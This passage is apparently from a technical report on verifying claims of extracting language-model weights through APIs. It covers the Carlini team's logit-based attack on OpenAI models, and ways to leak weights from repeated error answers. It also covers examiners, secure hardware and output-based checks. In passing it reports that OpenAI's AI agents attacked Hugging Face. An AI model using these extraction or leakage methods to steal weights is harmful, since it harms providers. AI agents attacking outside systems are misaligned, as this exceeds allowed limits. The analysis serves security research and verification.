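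*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports the first complete extraction of networks with eight hidden layers, each only eight neurons wide. On an MNIST network, the attack recovered 99.68% of the weights that can affect the output. That figure is high partly because about 93% of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to attack because the attacker controls its input directly. In one later layer the attack missed about 15% of the weights, so a missing weight could affect the answer on about a quarter of inputs. On the rest, the relative error was at most about 3 · 10⁻⁵. On a second network, for small photographs, the attack recovered 99.90% of the weights, and the missing ones did not affect the answer on about 73% of inputs.

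Testing each layer separately can make an attack look more successful than it is. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also attacked a network 16 neurons wide. When they attacked each layer separately, using perfect copies of all the layers before it, they recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in every deeper layer. When the attack had to rely on its own earlier results, errors built up and it stopped at the seventh layer, where it recovered only 12 of the 16 neurons, with low precision.

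An attack's code may also use information an outsider would not have. In the working draft *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) examined the reference code for an attack by Carlini, Shamir and others that is meant to see only a model's predicted label. They found that the code also reads the target's true weights, its hidden activations and the gaps between its logits. When they removed access to the logit gaps alone, the number of neurons recovered from one very small network fell from 142 of 256 to 24. The attack might still work from labels alone, and the code includes alternatives for some of these steps, but results obtained with the extra information don't show what an outsider could do.

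Checking only the finished copy's answers would have missed the problem. In the same experiments, removing the true weights made the recovered signs less accurate, but the final copies still agreed closely with the originals. An examiner who runs a claimant's code should therefore make sure the true weights are not on the same machine.

### What still separates these networks from production models

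In 2024 Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why the small-network attacks didn't scale to production language models. Such models take tokens as inputs, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount. They use activation functions other than ReLU, and they contain attention, normalisation and other components that the attacks couldn't handle. They are also orders of magnitude larger, and their APIs return outputs with limited precision.

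Researchers have since removed several restrictions, though mostly one at a time:

- **Outputs and architecture.** *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) concerns attacks that see only the predicted label. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the need to know the network's layout, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does so for convolutional networks, a common type for images.
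- **Attention.** *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies in theory how queries can recover attention weights, in what the paper itself calls a "somewhat simplified setting" without immediate implications.
- **Smooth activations.** Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked the feed-forward blocks of small transformers that classify images. These blocks use smooth functions, so their outputs have no sharp bends to find, but the way the outputs curve also depends on the weights.

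The last of these comes closest to a language model, but a large gap remains. Hasan and Vassilev recovered the directions of the neurons' weights with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 for one activation function and 0.94 for another, where 1 would be perfect. That is an error of about 20 degrees, much coarser than the nine decimal places achieved in 2020. The attack also needs to feed vectors of its choice directly into a block inside the model and read the block's output, whereas a commercial API accepts text and returns at most some scores for the next token.

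Size is another obstacle. Even the smallest LLaMA model has about 70,000 times as many weights as the largest network in the 2020 paper, and Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they saw no obvious way to extend their own attack beyond the last layer. A claimant who says they hold a whole production model therefore can't rely on the small-network results. The tests on open language models are much closer to the real case when the claim covers only the last layer.

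### What success on a known model leaves open

A claimant whose method passes on all six open models has shown that the method can work, but might never have run it on the secret target, or might have run it there and failed. Once a method is public, the verifier learns even less about a particular claimant from the test, because anyone with the code can pass.

If the weights are public, a claimant can pass the test without a working method. Anyone can download LLaMA's projection layer, multiply it by a random invertible matrix, add a little noise and present the result as an extraction. The examiner therefore has to run the attack independently or watch it run.

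The target may also differ from the test model in ways that affect the attack. Its API may return fewer scores, round them or add noise. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, so a method that worked on a commercial model in January 2024 could fail on the same model later. That failure would not refute the original claim.

Comparing the claimant's matrix with the real target's weights would show whether the claimant has the weights, but not how the claimant got them, because an employee who copied the file would also pass. That employee could avoid suspicion by mixing the columns and adding as much noise as an extraction normally leaves. The difference matters to the provider because it would respond to an extraction by changing the API and to a leak by finding out who had access to the file.

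### A fresh-model challenge

An examiner could avoid both the downloaded answer and the leaked file by creating a new model for the test. This follows the logic of Cloudflare's Heartbleed challenge, where contestants had to steal the key of a server set up for the purpose. Applied to model weights, the following design is a proposal:

1. The examiner and the claimant agree on a pass mark and on the interface. It should match the target's as it stood on the date of the claimed extraction, including its rounding and any defences.
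2. The examiner picks a hidden width at random from a long list, creates a model with new weights, and publishes a commitment to those weights.
3. The examiner serves the model from a machine that the claimant can reach only through the interface, and logs every query.
4. The claimant returns the extracted matrix by a deadline.
5. The examiner opens the commitment and publishes both matrices.

Nobody loses anything when a test model's weights become public, so the examiner can publish them at the end and anyone can repeat the alignment and compute the error. This is impossible with the real target, whose weights must stay secret. The commitment stops the examiner from swapping the weights after seeing the claimant's answer. The random width makes guessing much harder, since a guess among 1,000 equally likely widths has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

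The new weights must differ substantially from any public ones, because lightly retraining an open model would leave a public matrix close to the answer. To test a last-layer claim, the examiner could add random numbers to an open model's projection layer instead of training a language model from scratch. If these numbers are about as large as the original entries, someone who submits the original layer gets a relative error of about 70%, while a real extraction should get within a few percent. The model's answers would become much worse, but the logits would still lie in the column space of the new matrix, which is all the attack requires. To keep the width unpredictable, the examiner would need several open models of different widths or would have to train small ones. Testing a claim to have extracted a whole model would require a complete new network of similar size and design, which could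 be very expensive.

The public would still have to trust the examiner not to pass the weights to the claimant. Publishing the query log would help, since others could check whether the logged answers are enough to produce the matrix. But the log might reveal an attack that providers have not yet blocked, in which case a second examiner could check the log privately.

Passing this test would show that the claimant can extract weights through that interface, and a leak from the provider could not explain the result. It would not show that they had extracted the real target's weights, which also requires a comparison with those weights. Someone who passed both tests could have a working attack and still have gotten the target's weights from a leak, though the provider would then know that its interface was vulnerable.

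Carlini and colleagues' attack on OpenAI's models comes close to this design in that the weights were not public and OpenAI checked the answers. But the weights already existed inside the company, where Eric Wallace, one of the paper's fourteen authors, worked. This is not evidence of a leak, but the published error figures alone could not rule one out.

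## Confirmation by the provider or an examiner: the 2024 OpenAI case

A claimant willing to show the extracted weights to the provider can ask whether they are correct. Carlini and colleagues did this with OpenAI in 2024.

### From proof of concept to publication

In a blog post about the paper, Carlini and colleagues write that they found the attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs behind products such as ChatGPT. They built a proof of concept in November. In December they notified every vulnerable service they knew of, plus several popular services that were not vulnerable to this version of the attack but might be to a variant. They waited the standard 90 days for companies to fix the flaw. Google changed its API after that period, OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month. The peer-reviewed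 version appeared in July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It won a best paper award there, according to TWIML's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*.

The team got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models. Carlini and colleagues tested five of them, the only production models for which they had advance permission. They recovered the hidden width of all five and the projection layer of two:

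| Model | Hidden width | RMS error of extracted layer | Query cost, width | Query cost, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 5 · 10⁻⁴ | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 7 · 10⁻⁴ | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | not attempted | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | not attempted | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | not attempted | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

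OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Carlini and colleagues published three of them because OpenAI had since deprecated those models and they judged that disclosure would do no harm. They withheld the two GPT-3.5 widths at OpenAI's request. They also chose not to extract three of the layers, to protect the weights, and deleted all the attack data after their work with OpenAI.

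The published widths are slightly better evidence than widths usually are, because someone who assumed that babbage-002 had kept babbage's width would have wrongly guessed 2,048. But a well-informed outsider might still have guessed all three widths, so the two layers provide most of the evidence.

### What a reader has to take on trust

The two layer errors are about 40 and 29 times smaller than the random baseline of 2 · 10⁻², which suggests relative errors of about 2.5% and 3.5%. However, that baseline comes from the tests on open models. Carlini and colleagues don't give the typical size of an entry in OpenAI's matrices, so only someone with those matrices can check the percentages.

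The paper also contains two discrepancies. Its introduction gives the mean squared error for the OpenAI layers as 10⁻⁴. Taken literally, this is an RMS error of 10⁻², which is only half the random baseline and about 20 times worse than the figure for ada in the results table. The discussion of the results agrees with the table, so the introduction probably uses the wrong term. The paper also reports that both the width attack and the layer attack worked on all five models, but the notes to the table mark three of the layer attacks as not implemented. The table is almost certainly right, because the abstract and the blog post claim full layers only for ada and babbage. Anyone could settle both points in minutes if the matrices were public.

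The paper also doesn't make clear who compared the extracted matrices with the real ones. It names OpenAI as the source of the confirmation for the widths, but for the layers it says only that "we confirmed that our extracted weights are nearly identical to the actual weights". Whoever aligned the matrices and measured the error must have had both. OpenAI could have sent its weights out, but it is much more plausible that someone inside the company ran the comparison. A sceptic would want to know whether that person was Eric Wallace, the co-author who worked there, or a colleague with no stake in the paper.

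Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the comparison now, because OpenAI keeps the real matrices secret, the authors have deleted the extracted ones, and the API has changed. For the two GPT-3.5 models, readers don't know which width OpenAI confirmed. The authors could have published a commitment to each width with the paper. This would have fixed the numbers without revealing them, and the authors could have opened the commitments if OpenAI ever released the true values.

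Deleting the data also prevented the researchers from running a later test on GPT-3.5. After the main experiments, they devised a way to tell which type of normalisation a model uses. LayerNorm confines the hidden vectors to a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the model's width, but a learned constant then shifts the slice away from zero and hides this. Subtracting the average logit vector removes the shift, so the measured width drops by one if the model uses LayerNorm and stays the same if it uses RMSNorm. The researchers still had data from ada and babbage, and both showed the drop, as models descended from GPT-2 should. According to a footnote, they had already deleted the GPT-3.5 outputs because of security constraints.

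OpenAI could have kept the only copy of the extracted data, while the authors kept a commitment to it. This would have added little risk, since OpenAI already had the real weights. An examiner could have asked to see the data years later and used the commitment to check that nobody had altered it. If OpenAI had lost or destroyed the file, this check would have been impossible, but the public would still know that a specific file had existed.

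There are still good reasons to believe the result. OpenAI had little to gain from falsely confirming that outsiders had extracted part of its models, and both OpenAI and Google restricted features that some customers used. The same method worked on open models, where anyone can check it. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness and published their own estimate of the width of a GPT-3.5 model. But none of this evidence concerns the two matrices directly, so a reader who accepts the two error figures is relying on the authors' reputations and OpenAI's care.

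### What private confirmation does well

This route worked well for the people directly involved. The queries to recover the widths and layers of ada and babbage cost about $19 in total. The comparison used the target's actual weights, so nobody had to argue from similar models or infer a match from behaviour. Nobody released a stolen layer, and the two widths that OpenAI considered sensitive stayed private.

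It also led to fixes before the attack became public. According to the blog post by Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI and Google limited queries that both ask for token probabilities and adjust them. Attackers can still work around this limit, but the extraction then costs more. In their paper, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack is ten times cheaper with both features than without.

A provider can also check how the claimant got the weights, which comparing matrices cannot show. Extracting ada's layer took up to 20 million queries. Those queries should appear in the provider's logs under the claimant's account, in roughly the quantity and form the method needs. Obtaining a leaked file would not create these records. A dishonest claimant could send the queries anyway and then submit the leaked file, but the provider could test for this by running the method on its own logged responses.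 If those responses yield the submitted column space, the claimant did not need a leak to obtain it.

### When the provider refuses, denies or says nothing

All of this depended on a cooperative provider. Carlini and colleagues list Google's PaLM-2 among the models open to their attack, and Google changed its API in response. But their production results include no PaLM-2 width or layer because they had not received permission beforehand to extract one. They sent advance copies of the paper to every potentially affected company, including those where they "were unable to precisely verify" the attack. Google's fix suggests that the company took the weakness seriously, but it doesn't show whether anyone holds a particular matrix.

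A provider's silence is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on how the provider usually responds to claims. If a company denied every false claim and ignored the true ones, its silence would confirm the claim. To keep its silence from revealing anything, it would have to ignore false claims too. Many companies have a policy of not commenting on security claims, so outsiders should usually treat silence as no evidence either way.

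Even an honest denial can mislead. The provider may have retrained the model since the extraction, or compared the submitted matrix with its stored one when the API was using a version with decoy columns. "Nobody has stolen our model" is also true if the claimant has only the last layer. A claimant should therefore ask the provider to confirm or deny something specific, for example that the relative error between the submitted matrix and the matrix that served the API on a given date is below 10%. The provider can still refuse to answer, but it can't rely on the ambiguity of a word like "stolen", and a false answer is riskier because an employee, a court or an auditor could later check it against the weights.

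The claimant can prepare for a bad response by publishing a dated commitment to W′ before contacting the provider. If the provider's weights later become public, through a leak or the release of an old model, the claimant can open the commitment and anyone can run the alignment.

### Why the provider should answer once, with yes or no

A willing provider can give away its weights by answering too precisely. Suppose the secret consists of two numbers, w₁ and w₂, and the provider tells anyone who submits a guess exactly how far away it is. A claimant who knows nothing submits (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and learns that the squared distances are 25, 20 and 18:

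w₁² + w₂² = 25

(w₁ − 1)² + w₂² = 20

w₁² + (w₂ − 1)² = 18

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2w₁ − 1 = 5, so w₁ = 3. Subtracting the third from the first gives 2w₂ − 1 = 7, so w₂ = 4. The claimant now has both numbers without having extracted anything. Two answers would not have been enough, because (3, 4) and (3, −4) are the same distance from (0, 0) and the same distance from (1, 0).

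The same subtraction works for any number of weights. If the claimant submits all zeros, and then a candidate with a single 1 in position i, the two distances d₀ and dᵢ reveal that weight:

wᵢ = (d₀² − dᵢ² + 1) / 2

So n + 1 exact distances determine n unknown numbers, provided that the candidates don't all lie in one flat slice of the space, as three points on a line would in the example. An exact RMS error reveals as much as a distance, because it is the distance divided by √n. If ada has GPT-2's vocabulary, about 51 million answers would reveal its whole projection layer. That many requests would be impractical by email, but an automated checking service might answer them.

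The usual test aligns the matrices first, so its error depends only on the column space of the submission. Repeated answers can still leak the weights. Someone who already has the right column space can submit it with one direction missing and use the rise in error to measure how large W is in that direction. At a width of 1,024, exact answers for 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 well-chosen directions would determine W up to a rotation. The practical attack recovers less, because it determines W only up to an invertible matrix.

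Returning the alignment matrix G would be far worse, because a single answer would let the claimant multiply its W′ by G and get a close approximation of W in the provider's own coordinates.

Rounding the error reduces the leak. The 2024 paper gives one significant figure for each of two layers, which reveals practically nothing about individual weights. A "yes" or "no" leaks even less than a rounded number, unless the claimant can keep asking. By moving a candidate along a line and watching where the answer flips, a claimant could locate the flip to within one part in a million in about 20 questions, so the answers together can replace one precise distance.

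This is why the provider should answer only once. Both sides would agree on the pass mark in advance, the claimant would submit the complete matrix, and the provider would say whether it passes. The limit has to apply to the model as a whole, because a limit per claimant would let one person ask repeatedly under different names. A provider that receives many sincere claims could require a deposit or evidence from its query logs before using up an answer.

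A single yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, and usually much less. A matrix of random numbers has essentially no chance of passing, so someone who submits one learns nothing new from a "no". A successful claimant does learn from a "yes" that the weights are genuine. That confirmation could matter to a thief who wants to sell them, which is a reason for the provider to deal only with claimants who have identified themselves.

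Confirming a hidden width takes more care than confirming a layer, because a "yes" to a lucky guess discloses the whole secret and even a "no" shortens the list of plausible widths. With 256 candidates, someone who could ask whether the width was above or below a given value would need only eight questions. A provider should therefore decline to confirm a bare number and ask for the layer, or for logged outputs that show how the claimant measured the width. OpenAI confirmed two widths that it wanted to keep secret, but to a team whose experiment it had approved and which agreed not to publish them.

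### An examiner who sees both sets of weights

If the public distrusts the provider, both sides can give their matrices to an examiner, such as a government institute or a university laboratory, which runs the alignment and publishes only the verdict. The provider can then no longer deny a match that the examiner has seen. Aligning two last-layer matrices of ada's probable size takes a few hundred billion arithmetic operations, which an ordinary server can do in seconds to minutes.

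The provider could still cause a false "no" by handing over the wrong matrix. To rule this out, the examiner could ask for the complete model, run it on some prompts and compare the results with the live API. But companies guard complete models closely, and an examiner that held one would become a target for thieves. The examiner could also favour one side or make a mistake. Both sides could test for this by mixing real submissions with planted ones, such as a random matrix and a disguised copy of the true one, without telling the examiner which was which.

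An exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial precedent for giving outsiders this kind of access. Participants let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, use their most capable internal models and gave it a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants approved which non-public facts it could disclose. A provider with the same right could stop the examiner from publishing the result of an extraction test. An agreement about stolen weights would therefore have to guarantee, before anyone compares the matrices, that the examiner may publish the result either way.

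### Embedded evaluators

An examiner working inside the provider can make the comparison without the real weights leaving the provider's control. This became a practical possibility in September 2026. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September. Both companies also signed a White House accord that month promising independent outside auditors or evaluators.

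Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Its reason for using evaluators is close to the claimant's problem. It says some of the information behind its safety decisions would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows this information to outsiders who can publish reasoned conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

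These terms would not cover a test of extracted weights. CNA lists model architecture among the things METR can't access, and examining a projection layer reveals the model's hidden width. A shorter version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions only redactions of "certain model architecture details", which would let METR see the width but perhaps not publish it. METR could then still announce whether an extracted layer matches the real one, since that verdict reveals no architectural detail. Anthropic would have to agree to the test in either case.

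OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems, and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may see, including source code and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), depending on the needs of each evaluation. In principle, this is enough to compare two matrices, and the source code could help an assessor establish which checkpoint the API serves. But an assessor may only be able to run a checkpoint, not read its weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcement as saying that METR's access includes "sampling relevant checkpoints" from one training run.

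The access is also narrower than Altman pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and calls it "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and may ask for redactions of intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

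As Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. In the 2024 case, an engineer's remark that "the matrices matched" would therefore not be enough. Apollo would have to run the alignment itself or get a formal statement from OpenAI, and if OpenAI declined to give one, Apollo could say so. That would be more informative than ordinary silence, because readers would know that OpenAI had chosen not to answer a specific question.

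The assessments announced so far concern safety and alignment, and a test of stolen weights would need its own agreement. Such a test would fit the approach in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific claims by developers. Unlike most safety claims, a developer's claim that a submitted layer does not match its own can be checked numerically.

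A correct verdict can still mislead if the result falls close to the pass mark. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a dispute over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. The company told the public that the factor was "not yet" 2. METR used figures in a private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A layer with a relative error of 10.1% would fail a 10% test even though nobody could have produced it by guessing. A successful extraction should have an error of a few percent and a random matrix about 99%, so the parties can avoid this problem by setting the pass mark far from both, at 30% for example.

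Who pays the evaluator also matters. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds the work of Accenture, another of its embedded evaluators, and already runs a joint business group with it. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices. Even an evaluator with no financial tie depends on the provider for access to the weights and for future invitations.

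### Secure hardware that reports only the verdict

A computer can do part of the examiner's job if neither side is willing to show its matrix to a person. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, an area of memory designed to be unreadable even by the machine's owner. The chip takes a fingerprint of the program running there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets someone check remotely which program is running before sending it secrets.

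For extracted weights, such a test could work as follows:

1. The claimant and the provider agree on a short program that aligns two matrices, compares the relative error with a fixed pass mark, and outputs only yes or no. They publish its source code.
2. The program starts in the protected area, and each side checks the attestation against the published code.
3. Each side encrypts its matrix so that only this program can read it, and sends it in.
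4. The program outputs the verdict and a commitment to each matrix, all signed, and then erases the matrices.

The claimant never sees W, the provider never sees W′, and no examiner sees either. Outsiders can check the signature to confirm that the agreed program produced the verdict, whereas they could not verify a private remark from OpenAI. The commitments also record which matrices the program compared, in case either side later disputes the inputs.

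The public must now trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone who wrote the program. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas of this kind, sometimes by measuring timing or tampering with the hardware. Each side therefore has reason to distrust a test run on a machine the other controls. A data centre that belongs to neither side would be safer, but its operator would also have to be monitored.

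Limiting the program to a single answer is hard because whoever controls the machine can often restart it from its original state, in which it has no record of having answered. The parties need either a counter that survives restarts or a provider that encrypts W for one run only and refuses to send it again. Without either safeguard, a claimant could submit thousands of slightly different matrices and reconstruct the weights from the answers, even though the program works correctly.

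The chip also can't verify that the provider sent the right matrix. If OpenAI had sent random numbers in place of ada's projection layer, the program would have produced a properly signed "no". An embedded evaluator could watch the provider load the weights, but the result would then depend on a person again. Alternatively, the provider could publish a commitment to its weights before any dispute begins, so that the program can reject a matrix that doesn't match it.

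## Checks that need only the model's public outputs

A claimant whose provider won't answer can still have the claim checked against the API. Anyone who pays can query it, so a verifier can compare the claim with fresh outputs from the real model without seeing its weights.

### A width published without confirmation

In March 2024, the same month as Carlini and colleagues' paper, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta published *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, which also estimated a commercial model's width from its outputs alone. They collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions from version 0125 of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. They looked for the same sharp drop in singular values as Carlini and colleagues and found it between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. On open Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, the drop came exactly at the true width.

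Their published estimate is lower, about 4,096. They reasoned that developers usually choose powers of two, and that faulty outputs can only push the measured width up, because each one may add a direction that the model can't produce. 504 faulty outputs would move the drop to 4,600 if the true width were 4,096. That is about 8% of the collection, which is conceivable because the API sometimes returned different scores for the same request.

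The measurement is much better evidence that the width is at most 4,650 than that it is 4,096. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, so the width need not be a power of two. If it only has to be a multiple of 64, it could be 4,608, which is within the measured range and requires few or no faulty outputs.

Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI check the widths they had extracted for GPT-3.5 and withheld them at its request, but Finlayson and colleagues published theirs without OpenAI's confirmation. Finlayson and colleagues argued that this did little harm, because a width doesn't give a competitor the weights of the last layer or improve the competitor's own model. They also saw the leak as partly a benefit, since customers could use the same method to detect unannounced changes to a model.

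One team had its measurement of the model's width confirmed but didn't publish the number, while the other published an unconfirmed width. The two results together don't settle the width, because the teams measured different versions of the model.

### Whether a fresh output fits the claimed column space

A claim to hold the last layer allows a stronger check. Suppose the verifier has the claimant's matrix W′ and obtains a complete logit vector z from the API for a new prompt. After shifting z and the columns of W′ to average zero, the verifier finds the mixture of columns that comes closest to z and measures what is left:

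relative remainder = |z − W′ · x| / |z|

Here x holds the h mixing weights, and the bars denote a vector's length. The real model can only produce vectors in the column space of W, so if W′ has the same column space, the remainder is close to zero.

In the three-token toy model, W was (2, 4, 6) and one prompt gave the logits (6, 12, 18). After the shift, W becomes (−2, 0, 2) and the logits become (−6, 0, 6). The shifted logits are exactly three times the shifted W, so the remainder is zero. If a claimant submits (1, 0, 0) instead, the closest multiple of its shifted version is (−6, 3, 3). The remainder is then (0, −3, 3), which is half as long as the shifted logit vector.

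Guessing works much worse at realistic sizes. With a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,257, about 99% of a random vector's length falls outside the claimed space, and a random matrix misses the same share after alignment. An extraction as accurate as those from ada and babbage should leave at most a few percent outside.

Another language model's outputs might fit better than random vectors do, so Finlayson and colleagues tested this with copies of small Pythia models saved at different points in training. An output from Pythia-70M after 120,000 training steps fitted the column space of that copy, but not those of the copies saved just before and after it, or those of similar models.

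This sensitivity also means that an honest claimant will fail if the provider has retrained the whole model since the extraction. The claimant still passes if the provider has changed only a hidden system prompt or some earlier layers, because the column space stays the same.

The verifier needs more than h scores for the same prompt, because h mixing weights can reproduce any h numbers exactly. With m scores, the best fit to a random vector leaves about √(1 − h/m) of its length unexplained, which is 71% when m is twice h and zero when m equals h.

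Passing the check shows only that the claimant knows the space the model's outputs span. Anyone can pass by recording h linearly independent outputs from the API and using them as the columns of a matrix, since that matrix has the right column space. This doesn't undermine a claim to have extracted the last layer, because Carlini and colleagues' attack recovers no more than that space. But passing is no evidence that the claimant has any earlier layers.

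The claimant also needs a way to take the test without handing over W′. One possible design uses another result from the 2024 paper by Finlayson and colleagues, which showed that someone who knows the column space can work out a complete logit vector from h of its scores. The verifier obtains the complete vector for a secret prompt, gives the claimant slightly more than h of its scores, and asks for the others. For a model of ada's probable size, an honest claimant can fill in about 49,000 missing scores. The verifier learns nothing new because it already has them. A dishonest verifier could send invented scores instead. Each reply would then reveal another vector in the column space, and 1,024 well-chosen requests would reveal all of it, so the claimant should answer only a few.

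The public can run this check only while the API provides complete logit vectors or enough information to reconstruct them, so the check stops working once the provider restricts those outputs to prevent the attack. Until then, someone who can obtain one complete vector to check a claim can usually obtain h of them and extract the layer too.

A provider that wanted claims to remain checkable could occasionally publish a complete logit vector. Each vector would reveal one of the 1,024 dimensions. Claimants would have to commit to W′ before each publication, because anyone can make a published vector fit by adding it to W′ as a column.

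### The ellipse signature

A harder test uses the ellipsoid that results from normalisation. A model's logit vectors lie on the surface of this ellipsoid, inside the model's column space. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) calls this surface the model's ellipse and proposes using it to identify which model produced an output.

Suppose the width is two, and W stretches one coordinate by a factor of three and leaves the other alone. Hidden vectors on a circle of radius 1 then produce outputs on the ellipse x²/9 + y² = 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on this ellipse. Their average, (1.5, 0.5), is in the same plane and would pass the column-space check, but it is not on the ellipse, because 1.5²/9 + 0.5² is 0.5 instead of 1. In general, mixing recorded outputs gives new vectors in the right space that almost never lie on the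 ellipse. A checker who knows the last layer can detect this by undoing the layer and checking whether the result has length 1. For the average above, the result is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the signature on models from four open families: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. They first moved each model's outputs into the column spaces of the other models, so that the column-space check could not distinguish them. Each model's own outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to its ellipse than the other models' outputs were. The test even distinguished OLMo 2 from the last copy saved before its final version.

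As far as anyone knows, producing a new point on the ellipse without the model's weights requires working out the ellipse first. The same paper worked out the ellipse for a model with one million parameters and a width of 64, and the result closely matched the true last layer. The stretching factors were slightly too small, because normalisation layers include a tiny constant that keeps the outputs just inside the ellipse.

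The method requires far more queries and computation for larger models. If d is the hidden width, the general equation for such a surface has d(d + 3)/2 unknown numbers, and each output supplies one equation. Collecting the outputs takes O(d³ log d) queries through an API that returns a few scores at a time, and solving the equations takes O(d⁶) time. These expressions leave out constant factors, so the last row of the table is useful for comparing widths but does not give an exact number of steps.

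| | Width 64 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs needed, d(d + 3)/2 | 2,144 | 8,394,752 |
| d⁶ | about 7 · 10¹⁰ | about 5 · 10²¹ |

If solving the equations took one second at width 64, it would take about 2,200 years at width 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program at widths up to 256 and extrapolated that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years, though they warn that this is only a rough guide. At September 2025 prices, they estimate that the outputs alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming a width of 4,650.

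The difficulty of forging outputs falls well short of a cryptographic guarantee. The computation required grows only polynomially with the model's width, and Finlayson and colleagues can't rule out a faster method.

Still, a claimant who could produce fresh points on a large model's ellipse would very probably have its last layer up to a rotation, which is more than Carlini and colleagues recovered from ada. But no known attack could practically extract that much from a model 4,096 wide, so a leaked file would be a likelier explanation than an extraction attack. The claimant might also have none of the earlier layers, because anyone with the last layer can produce points on the ellipse by multiplying random points on the sphere by W.

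The public can't run this test, because the checker needs the ellipse too. Finlayson and colleagues compare the test to a message authentication code, in which the sender uses a secret key to compute a tag for each message, and the receiver checks the tag by repeating the computation with the same key. Anyone who can check an output against the ellipse can also forge one that passes, unlike the holder of an RSA public key, who can check signatures but not forge them. Publishing the ellipse would therefore make the test worthless and release the last layer, up to a rotation.

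The paper describes a hypothetical law requiring providers to share their ellipses with a trusted third party, which could settle disputes over whether a model produced a harmful answer. The same party could test claimants. But if it held the provider's whole last layer, it could more simply compare that matrix with the claimant's W′, so the ellipse would mainly help when a claimant refuses to show W′ even to an examiner.

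### Testing a working copy, and the forwarding problem

A claimant who says they have a working copy can offer a live demonstration in which the verifier sends the same prompts to the copy and to the provider's API. Comparing token probabilities reveals much more than comparing text. But even the real model doesn't return exactly the same probabilities every time, because its calculations depend slightly on the hardware and on other customers' requests.

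Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with this variation by averaging. They send the prompt "x" to each of two models ten times and ask for one token in reply. For every token that appears in the results, they average its log probability for each model and take the absolute difference between the two averages. They then average these differences across tokens. To see whether chance could explain the result, they repeatedly split the 20 responses at random into two groups and count how often the groups differ by at least as much as the models did.

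In tests on five open models, this method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. A distilled imitator should differ from the original by far more than that. But an honest claimant could fail such a sensitive test, because different hardware or software can shift the averages. The verifier should measure how much known copies of an open model differ across machines before setting a pass mark.

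A claimant with no copy of the model can pass these checks for no more than the price of the queries, by forwarding every prompt to the real API and returning its answers. The probabilities will match because they are the provider's own. Complete logit vectors obtained this way will also lie in the right column space and on the right ellipse.

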